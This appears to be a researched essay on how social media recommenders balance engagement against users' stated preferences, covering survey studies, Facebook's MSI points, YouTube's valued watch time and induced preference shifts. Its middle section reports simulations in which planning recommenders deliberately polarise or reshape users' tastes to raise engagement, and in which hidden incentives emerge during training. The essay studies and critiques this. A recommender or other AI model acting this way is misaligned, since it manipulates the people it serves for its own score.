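This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one. But the drops in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. A Democrat's feed, for example, would lose Republicans' tweets and insults aimed at Democrats, but keep most of the insults aimed at Republicans.

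On Facebook, engagement favoured people's own race or religion more than their answers did, whereas on Twitter, people's answers favoured their own political side more than engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. If so, giving people more time to think would not necessarily make them want to hear from their opponents.

The result also depends on which tweets were available. Half of them came from the engagement-based feed, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side, which users might have welcomed.

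Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the opposing side. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Suppose the potter says yes to six of her twenty tweets, is indifferent to nine and says no to five. Her ten-tweet feed must contain the six and any four of the nine. The total rating is 6 whichever four the system picks, so by her own answers she loses nothing if it picks ones that aren't hostile. The method works because a three-point scale produces many ties. On a finer scale, the potter might slightly prefer some of the hostile tweets, and the platform would then have to decide whether to overrule her.

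Kim and colleagues asked a different question and got a more encouraging result. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who had all engaged with low-quality news in a mock feed but given it at most one of their ten coins. Each participant picked one of three imaginary users, such as an undecided 18-year-old or a conservative 21-year-old, and arranged a news feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement.

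Participants' feeds resembled the engagement-based order less than random feeds did (p = 0.01), so participants tended to put the most popular posts lower down or leave them out. If they had ignored engagement, their feeds should have resembled that order about as much as random feeds did. Their feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left and right about as much as the engagement-based feed, which was mixed because the researchers had chosen a balanced set of posts.

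The comparison does not show how common such gaps are, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who had no gap. They also used the same engagement-based feed for everyone, whereas a real platform would have adapted it to each user. Participants were also choosing for someone else. The potter might say that a young voter should hear from both parties, then answer no when asked in a survey whether she wants to see a tweet from the party she dislikes. Both are stated preferences, but a platform would build a different feed depending on which one it followed.

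### Whether answers should outrank actions

The two-systems model assumes that a person's reflective side speaks for her. The argument for giving her answers priority over her clicks makes the same assumption:

1. Habit, curiosity and prejudice influence people more when they react quickly than when they stop to think.
2. People don't want these influences to decide what they see.
3. Survey answers are less subject to them than clicks are.
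4. So when a person's answers and clicks conflict, her answers are better evidence of what she wants.

The first film experiment supports the first premise. The second premise is plausible for prejudice but doubtful for curiosity, because the potter may be glad that her curiosity led her to a video about Korean roof tiles she would never have asked for. There are several objections to the third premise, since surveys have distortions of their own.

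When asked what they want, people may answer as the person they would like to be. Only five of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants said an ideal news feed should provide entertainment, while eleven mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy. In the Pew survey, about nine in ten teenage users gave entertainment as a reason for using each app. News feeds and whole apps serve different purposes, but people who describe a feed for the person they would like to be may well leave out entertainment.

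Agan and colleagues reply that their participants didn't know the study was about race. They asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, and none mentioned race. To hide a preference for their own race, people would also have had to keep a running count while rating dozens of posts. This is convincing for race, but it doesn't help with embarrassing posts such as celebrity gossip, because people can hide an interest in those without keeping count.

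For political hostility, the Twitter results partly answer the objection that users were trying to look good. Users who wanted to appear fair-minded should have rejected insults to their opponents as well as insults to their own side. Ranking posts by their answers left insults to opponents at about the same level, so they can't have been trying very hard to look good. Some may still have felt free to dislike their opponents but ashamed of enjoying the fight.

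Survey fatigue is less of a worry. Milli and colleagues asked several questions about each of about twenty tweets, and some people probably stopped paying attention. But the tweets from the two feeds were in random order, so tired users had no reason to rate one feed lower. Careless answers would mostly have made the measured differences between the feeds smaller. That could explain why the overall preference for the engagement-based feed was so small, but not why users wanted its political tweets less.

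Another objection is that users give up nothing by answering. The potter can say yes to a two-hour documentary on medieval kilns without spending an evening watching it. Kim and colleagues' coins partly address this, since a coin spent on one post can't be spent on another, but nobody had to use the resulting feed. The bids for transcription work went further because they could lead to actual work and pay. A platform could similarly make answers more consequential by telling users that their answers will change next week's feed. But clicks also require little of users, since opening a comment section takes only a second, so the objection is a better reason to doubt both answers and clicks than to prefer clicks.

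Some people may also have no settled preference. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought many users don't have strong preferences about news, and another said someone might feel liberal on some days and different on others. Such users' survey answers may depend on the moment as much as their clicks do.

The objections undermine a general rule that what people say should count for more than what they do, but they don't justify ignoring what people say. The potter's answer deserves more weight when she knows how she has been spending her time, gives the same answer on different days and would accept the consequences. If she sees that she watched forty quarrels last week and still asks for fewer, a platform would need a good reason to keep showing her so many. Her behaviour is the better guide to things she can hardly judge in advance, such as whether she will find a new comedian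 funny. The platform can't learn much from either about whether a post will help her sell pots, because she doesn't know that herself.

Even a user's considered preference would show only what she wants for herself. Suppose she thinks it over for a week and decides that she does enjoy posts insulting the other political party. The people being insulted would still have an interest in how widely those posts spread.

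## How the feed changes the behaviour and goals it learns from

Clicks and survey answers both describe a user at one moment, when months of ranked posts may already have influenced her. The feed affects what she sees, whom she follows, what she posts and perhaps what she wants. The platform then trains the next version of its model on the results.

Suppose the potter clicks on twice as many quarrels in June as she did in January. Several things could have happened:

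| Process | Example |
|---|---|
| The system learned her preference better | She always enjoyed a quarrel, but the old model rarely showed her one. |
| Her preference shifted | She had no taste for quarrels until she had seen hundreds of them. |
| She became more predictable | She used to join either side, depending on her mood. Now she always joins the same side, so the system knows which quarrels to show her. |
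| People adapted on purpose | She clicks on quarrels about glazes because she hopes to get more posts about glazes, or other potters stage quarrels because quarrels get views. |

A user can become more predictable without engaging more. If the potter clicks on half the quarrels she sees, a system can only guess which ones. If she comes to click on 90 per cent of them, or only 10 per cent, it can predict her response correctly nine times in ten. Either change is equally useful to a system scored on accuracy, but a system scored on clicks gains only if she clicks more.

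As a system keeps retraining on its own users, it may learn about them, they may change, or it may teach them to behave in ways that raise its score. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that these possibilities are hard to tell apart, and the platform's records rarely show which one occurred.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

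In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to get people off the app at night with short clips of 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of users, and stopped doing so for each user once it had shown them one.

Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes this to the system learning more accurately what users liked. The system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and lacked the data to correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content.

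This explanation is plausible, but the clips could also have produced the same figures by giving people a new interest in celebrities. The effect is also surprisingly large. The campaign raised the share of users who got a reminder from about 2 to 18 per cent. If it affected nobody else, late-night use among the extra 16 per cent must have risen by about 90 per cent of the average user's late-night use. People who are awake at that hour use the app more than average at night, so the rise was smaller relative to their own habits, but it is still a lot to expect from one clip of under thirty seconds.

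The campaign was meant to help people sleep, but they spent more of the night watching videos. A better match between the videos and their tastes would not make the campaign a success either.

### Why planning ahead rewards a preference shift

A recommender has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score, whether or not anybody intended it. Suppose the potter clicks on 40 per cent of pottery videos and 20 per cent of quarrels, and each quarrel she sees raises her click rate on quarrels by ten percentage points, up to 70 per cent.

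A system that scores each post alone will always show her pottery. So will one that maximises clicks over four posts, because four pottery videos bring 1.6 clicks on average and four quarrels bring 1.4. Over thirty posts, however, pottery brings 12 clicks and quarrels bring 19.5, so a system that plans that far ahead gets more clicks by showing her quarrels, even though she doesn't want them yet.

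The short-sighted system gains nothing by changing her taste, but it can still help change it. If friends happen to send her three quarrels, her click rate for the next one will be 50 per cent. The system will then rank quarrels above pottery and shift her taste further towards quarrels.

Platforms can use reinforcement learning to make a recommender plan ahead, and both YouTube and Meta have worked on this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared planning and short-sighted recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to supply. In the simulation, users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement if it can move users towards those tastes.

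The table shows scores for the posts users chose over ten rounds, based on the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

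The planning system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the posts users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues then trained a system to maximise the sum of all three measures, which penalises it for moving people away from their original tastes or from those they would develop under a random feed. This largely prevented the shift, but it reduced engagement by 30 per cent, to below even the short-sighted system's level. They describe this loss as slight, though few platforms would accept it voluntarily.

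Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict how users' preferences would shift, using the posts users had been offered and the ones they had chosen. A penalised system trained entirely on these predictions did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. A platform might therefore be able to estimate how a new recommender would affect tastes before launching it. But it would need a good formula for how people choose given their tastes, and real tastes probably change in more complicated ways than simulated ones.

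Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase engagement over time. They say a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect what users want. This definition excludes some preference shifts, such as the potter coming to love roof tiles after the system shows her a video it would have shown her anyway.

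In one simulation, a planning system recommended thirty political articles to each user, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan. The system first tested left-wing users' reactions, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they were unlikely to click on. Once this had made them more partisan, it spent the second half showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because they could not be polarised in the simulation.

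A much simpler system, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with each user's favourite source, scored about as well. Tampering therefore gained little, yet Kasirzadeh and Evans found that training repeatedly led to it.

The researchers designed both simulations so that a system could score higher by changing users. That is a fair way to test whether a planning system will find such an opportunity, but it doesn't show how often one exists with real users. A real system would also have to find it among thousands of topics and much noisier reactions.

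### Incentives that short-sightedness hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that rewarding a recommender only for the next click may not be enough to prevent the trouble, though it is the obvious remedy if planning is the cause. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and they tested what makes a system start acting on hidden incentives.

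In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program chooses on each turn whether to invest. Investing loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A program rewarded only for the current turn should never invest, and with ordinary training, such programs almost never did. But when the researchers trained many of them side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the programs often learned to invest. Programs that happened to invest scored higher, so the training process copied them.

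One short-sighted method failed even without an outer process, investing 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its choice from one turn to the next, so it attributed the reward from the previous turn's investment to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Adding the outer process made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. It increased these shifts only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. A system can thus make its audience more predictable by losing the people it predicts badly, even if nobody's interests change.

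Moving each program between copies of its environment leaves the return on its investments to another program. This mostly solved the problem in the investment game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

Platform teams also run an outer selection process when they choose between ranking formulas by retention. Even if each formula scores posts one at a time, choosing by retention favours a formula that happens to give people tastes or habits that bring them back. Krueger and colleagues studied only automated selection among many programs, and a team that compares two formulas a month has far fewer chances to find such an effect by accident.

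### Users who click to steer the feed

Users can also try to change the recommender. The potter might enjoy a comedy clip but skip it because she doesn't want fifty more. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this, using a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 people who each listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

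People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most to the system liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed that listening time mattered most. Everyone heard songs from the same random pool, so the difference came from what people believed about the system. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't, and moved on from songs sooner.

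Some participants may have just followed hints in the instructions, but people expecting recommendations also paused and jumped around within songs more, which nobody had mentioned to them. Information about the system had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. This is harder for the theory to explain, because if people were trying to steer their recommendations, the information should have mattered more to those who expected to receive them. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to train a recommender.

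In a follow-up survey, about 47 per cent described steering recommendations on the platforms they normally use. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others used private browsing to keep a click out of their history. The survey question gave examples of steering, which may have prompted some of these answers, and ChatGPT sorted the answers into categories. The experiment used music rather than social media, and it can't show what share of people steered.

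If users often steer their feeds, they may like a post to get more of the same as well as to react to it. Suppose a new ranking formula gives the potter a worse feed and she responds by liking every pottery video she can find. An A/B test would record a rise in likes, and the platform might adopt the formula she was trying to correct.

### Learning outrage from likes

People who post also adapt, often without planning to. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and ran two experiments with 240 participants. Users who got likes and retweets for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. Axios' *Online outrage's feedback loop* (2021) reports that people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall, but people in moderate networks responded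 more to the feedback. Molly Crockett, a psychologist who worked on the study, told Yale Alumni Magazine that this suggests how moderate groups can become radicalised.

This study is about what people write after getting likes, while the models of posting described earlier dealt mostly with how soon they post again. A shared cause, such as a growing scandal, could explain part of the link in the Twitter data, as in De and colleagues' study. The experiments are less open to this objection, but they were small.

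Angrier writing also doesn't prove that the writer has become angrier. The potter may feel much as she always did but have found that complaining about mass-produced mugs gets her videos seen. Either way, her followers' feeds now contain more complaints, and the next model learns from how people react to them.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed also measured their political views. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could separate the effect of switching the algorithm on from that of switching it off.

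Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among users switched to the algorithmic feed, 25 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on views. The estimate of 0.02 standard deviations was precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

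Changes in whom people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the people who were switched had gone back, their chronological feeds would have contained about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who stayed. Among long-standing users of the algorithm, switching it off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they still saw posts from many of the same accounts.

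Gauthier and colleagues conclude that exposure to the algorithm has persistent effects. They surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks but not again months later, so they infer persistence from the follow lists and from the lack of change when the algorithm was switched off. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences left the results intact, but these people may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as having a stronger wish to control what they see.

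A new follow doesn't necessarily mean a new preference, because some users may have discovered accounts they would have liked all along, as the viewers of the celebrity clips may have. The survey answers are better evidence that something in the users changed, although a view about Trump or Ukraine isn't a goal in the way that selling pots is.

Comparisons with a chronological feed, such as Milli and colleagues', may understate how much ranking has changed what people see, partly because the chronological feed includes accounts that the algorithm led people to follow.

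### Small effects and no effects

The same experiment found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Life satisfaction didn't change significantly either. The shift in policy views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

During the 2020 US election, a large study of Facebook and Instagram replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This considerably changed the political content they saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. This may be partly because switching an algorithm off doesn't undo the effects it has already had. That can't fully explain the result for polarisation, however, since switching X's algorithm on didn't increase polarisation either.

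Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalisation surrounds people with increasingly one-sided material. This counts against the popular idea that YouTube's recommendations routinely lead ordinary viewers to more and more extreme videos. A few viewers who already look for such videos could still get more of them, but an average over all users would hardly show this.

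Users' tastes can also persist when the feed changes. In Kalra's experiment in India, users whose feeds contained less toxic content shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. If people simply came to want whatever the feed gave them, that proportion should have fallen.

These results make it unlikely that ranking can greatly change most people's politics within weeks. They are less informative about smaller goals, such as a potter's desire for more followers, because people probably hold those less firmly than their party loyalties and researchers have rarely measured them.

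### Choosing between her earlier and later goals

Suppose the potter's main goal in January is to sell pots. A sale is worth 5 points to her, and a thousand new followers are worth 1. The platform can give her one of two feeds until June. The customer feed would bring her 8 sales and 1,000 followers and leave her goals as they are. The audience feed would bring her 4 sales and 5,000 followers, but it would also change her goals, so that by June a sale would be worth 2 points to her and a thousand new followers would be worth 6.

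| | By her January values | By her June values after the audience feed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer feed | 41 | 22 |
| Audience feed | 25 | 38 |

Each feed is better than the other by the values she would have after using it. Comparing the 41 with the 38 doesn't tell us which is better overall, because the two columns use different scales. We would need a way to compare the satisfaction of a potter who wants sales with that of a potter who wants followers, and we can't get one from her choices.

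The platform could serve the goals she had in January. This would protect her from a system that would profit by changing her, but it would also prevent her from learning to want anything new. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues call original preferences a very crude standard. The standard also fails for the nineteen-year-old who hasn't decided what she wants from pottery, because she has no earlier goal for the platform to serve.

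Judging the feed by the goals she has in June allows for her growth, but it also counts any change that makes her easier to satisfy as a success. The planning system in Carroll's simulation did best by this standard and worst by the other two. Carroll's alternative is to ask what she would have wanted after seeing a random feed. This removes the influence of the platform's aims, but it is hard to see why tastes formed by random posts should be given special weight.

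Ashton and Franklin argue that none of this can be settled without knowing what people want to want. They call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure may like a film but wish she didn't, and one of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but would be glad to like them. He would welcome a recommender giving him a taste for mushrooms, but a system penalised for every shift in users' preferences would avoid doing so. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from learning something but resent one that somebody else engineered. Ashton and Franklin suggest that platforms tell users how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance.

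This works well for the potter in January. If the platform asked whether she wanted to become someone who checks her follower count every hour, she would say no, and the platform would rule out the audience feed. By June, neither her clicks nor an ordinary survey would reveal that objection.

But in June she may also be glad that she cares about her count, because it makes her feel like a professional. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and so make its changes to their other preferences look legitimate. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A new burger bar, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. A displayed count may be an exception, if Nguyen is right that such numbers can replace people's values. Asking what she thinks of her new meta-preference doesn't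 settle the matter, because the same question arises about her answer.

How she came to care about her followers may be a better guide than whether she now approves. Perhaps she started teaching beginners to glaze, enjoyed it, and wants more viewers so that more people will learn. Or perhaps the app showed her follower count every time she opened it, and checking it became a habit. In January, she might have accepted the first change and rejected the second, even if both led to the same clicks in June. Hiding the count for a month could help to tell them apart, because if she cares about teaching, she would still enjoy her pupils' questions and finished pots.

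Consent also depends on forecasting how the feed will change the user. The platform that made the bedtime reminders mispredicted even the direction of their average effect, so a warning to one potter about how a feed would change her would be little more than a guess.

The potter's earlier wishes deserve extra weight when the platform profits from the change. It earns more if she checks her count every hour, and it helped form that habit, so her approval in June is weaker evidence of what she wants than her refusal in January. But her earlier wishes can't decide the matter forever. If she has seen how she spends her evenings, has gone a month without the count and still wants an audience, a platform that kept steering her back to sales would be imposing a goal she no longer has.

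## Objectives built from surveys, return visits and reweighted engagement

A platform still has to rank the potter's next feed automatically, whichever of her goals it decides to respect. The smallest change it can make is to predict the same actions but weight them differently. It can also add a prediction of how she would answer a survey, or use her behaviour to estimate the value of a post, which it can't observe directly.

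### Facebook's attempt to score friendship

Facebook had been adjusting its weights for years before its best-known change. Two Facebook engineers, Wang and Zhuo (2015), wrote in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos* that people often found a post meaningful without wanting to like, comment on or share it. So the company had begun to count the time they spent on it.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's main feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than such interaction, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for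 years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the value of a like because it took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression.

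We apply these points to the predictions invented earlier for the potter, treating every comment as significant. Her friend's news earns 0.30 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.50 points, and the quarrel between strangers earns 0.10 + 30 × 0.12 = 3.70. The news ranks first only if the multiplier for friends is more than about two and a half times the one for strangers. If her friend is one of the people quarrelling, the multiplier helps the quarrel instead.

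Facebook built the first version quickly. CNN Business quotes an internal note from December 2017 in which an employee asked how anyone could use rigorous research to set the weights "in a little over one month". A Facebook spokeswoman said that significant research had led to MSI, that the company had tested several versions before launch, and that the change was less drastic than it sounded because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares.

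The change worked by some measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

But staff also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the formula rewarded heavily. Publishers and political parties had adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that a post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled.

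The evidence on user satisfaction is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites internal comparisons with users whose feeds had not changed. In these, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

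The comparisons are better evidence of how the new ranking affected an individual viewer, because people could have come to dislike Facebook in 2018 for many other reasons. However, the comparisons can't measure the harm done by publishers who adapted, because when a party wrote angrier posts, users with the old ranking could see them too.

Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including reducing "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Reducing it for political and health content cut the spread of false posts in tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if doing so would significantly lower MSI.

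Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team working to limit the damage. By August 2021, Facebook was testing a lower weight for predicted comments and shares on political posts. A company spokesperson quoted by Canal Meio said the goal of MSI had not changed but the company continually updated the formula.

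The points from 2018 are therefore a poor guide to Facebook today. Meta's current description of its short-video ranking, *Facebook Reels AI system*, mentions predicted relevance and value but gives no weights. Meta has also tried measuring friendship differently. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Friend Bubbles* (2026), a summary of a post by Meta's engineers, Meta trains one model on survey answers to estimate how close two people are, and another on how users respond to small pictures of friends who liked a video. Asking people who their close friends are is probably a better measure than counting comments. But the system often shows the potter a stranger's video that her friend liked, which is no substitute for news from him.

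### From clicks to star ratings on YouTube

YouTube moved further from engagement, in stages. YouTube says its system treated a click as a strong sign that a viewer would find a video satisfying until 2011, when staff noticed that people also clicked on videos they didn't want. For example, a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos that turned out to show someone talking about the match in a bedroom.

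In 2012, YouTube added watch time to the signals it used to recommend videos, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long term. But viewers could also stay up late watching videos they later regretted, so YouTube began asking some of them to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

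Most viewings never get a rating, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings it has and uses it to predict how everyone else would answer. It keeps some ratings out of the training data to check the predictions.

Suppose the potter would watch a video about a feud between two famous potters for 15 minutes and a kiln repair video for 6. If the model predicts a 20 per cent chance of a high rating for the feud video and an 80 per cent chance for the repair video, their expected valued watch times are 15 × 0.2 = 3 minutes and 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 minutes. Switching from watch time to valued watch time would therefore move the repair video above the feud video in the ranking.

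For news and scientific topics, YouTube uses the judgements of trained human evaluators to promote or demote videos, regardless of how viewers rate them. It notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat.

### What other platforms have learned

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop where 18 people from industry and research, representing seven large platforms, compared what they knew. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. In 2020, giving users a mostly chronological feed cut their time on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. The ranked feeds in these comparisons also used other signals, so predicted engagement may not explain all of the difference.

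Platforms can often retain more users by giving up some engagement at first. Facebook stopped using several measures of quality, including its penalty for clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launch, which is too short to detect either reversal.

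Setting the weights to maximise retention directly is difficult because a platform would need many large experiments lasting months to compare even a small share of the possible formulas. Estimates from past behaviour are more precise, but they may be wrong because keen users differ from casual ones in ways the platform can't observe. Participants agreed that actions requiring more effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones.

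Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about this relationship.

One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Such a model accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in answers and would often be wrong about a single post, but it can still improve a feed. If predictions and answers follow a bell curve, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean.

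Answers also depend on the wording of the question. People answer differently when asked whether a post is "good for the world" than when asked whether they like it. On five-point scales, most answers are a 4 or a 5, so one YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms tried different wordings until the answers matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can use an innocuous question chosen this way to justify a more controversial decision to demote certain posts.

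### Too few answers, and from the wrong people

Surveys interrupt people, so platforms show few of them, and most users ignore those they see. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, reports that the platform's surveys appear on about 0.5 per cent of video views and that users click on fewer than 2 per cent of those surveys. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. At that rate, someone who watches a hundred videos a day answers less than once every hundred days, so the system infers her satisfaction almost entirely from other people's answers.

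People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a video's viewers are satisfied, and 3 per cent of the satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1 per cent of the others do. Three quarters of the answers will then be favourable. Platforms can give more weight to answers from groups that rarely reply, such as new or less active users. This corrects the bias only if, within each group, the people who reply feel the same as those who don't.

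Survey answers are also far outnumbered by clicks during training. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own small set of parameters, which clicks can't overwrite. The main ranking model learns from comparisons between videos people said they were satisfied with and videos they said they weren't.

To check that the survey answers were meaningful, Li and colleagues showed that viewers who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual. This is evidence that the answers weren't random. But if the survey is meant to correct errors in engagement as a measure of what users want, its agreement with engagement can't show that it does.

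The prediction models have a similar limit. The model in Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) takes the main system's predictions of engagement as inputs, along with features of the user and the video. If all these inputs are the same for a video that delights the potter and one that hooks her, the model has to give both videos the same score.

### Three recent tests

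Meta's model predicts how users would answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's earlier rules labelled a video as matching a user's interests, the user said it did only 48.3 per cent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent. It also identified 66.1 per cent of the videos that did match, up from 45.4 per cent. Meta now boosts videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones. It tested the change on more than 10 million users.

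In *Retentive Relevance*, another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and a similar number for each of two other questions, one about interests and one about whether a video was worth the user's time. When they added the answers about returning, the accuracy of a model that predicted who would come back the next day rose from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding the answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

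The table compares the new rankings with the old ones in live tests. Li and colleagues tested theirs in two parts of Kuaishou, so each of their results has two figures.

| | Engagement | Return visits | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Total engagement +5.2% | Improved, no figure given | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
| Li and colleagues, 7 days | Watch time +0.56%, +0.46% | Seven-day retention measure +0.042%, +0.043% | "Satisfied" +0.93%, +0.53% |
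| Bakhshi and colleagues, 14 days | Like rate +0.17% | Sessions per user +0.030% | Not reported |

Engagement and retention rose together in all three, so platforms can evidently use survey answers without sacrificing either. But the gains in retention were tiny. An increase of 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of ±0.026, is one extra session in about 3,300. Bakhshi and colleagues found larger effects on complaints. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36 per cent and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent, which suggests that the new ranking removed some posts people disliked.

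People can also expect to return to an app without being glad to. If the potter opens the app on the bus every morning out of habit, she can truthfully say she is "very likely" to return while wishing she could stop. A student who stays on TikTok only because everyone else does could give the same answer. Answers to the question predict behaviour well partly because respondents are asked to predict their own behaviour.

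Meta found that answers to the question about interests didn't help to predict who would return, but that ranking by them improved retention. Both can be true because one answer about one video may be of little help in predicting whether someone opens the app tomorrow, while hundreds of slightly better recommendations could still bring her back a little more often.

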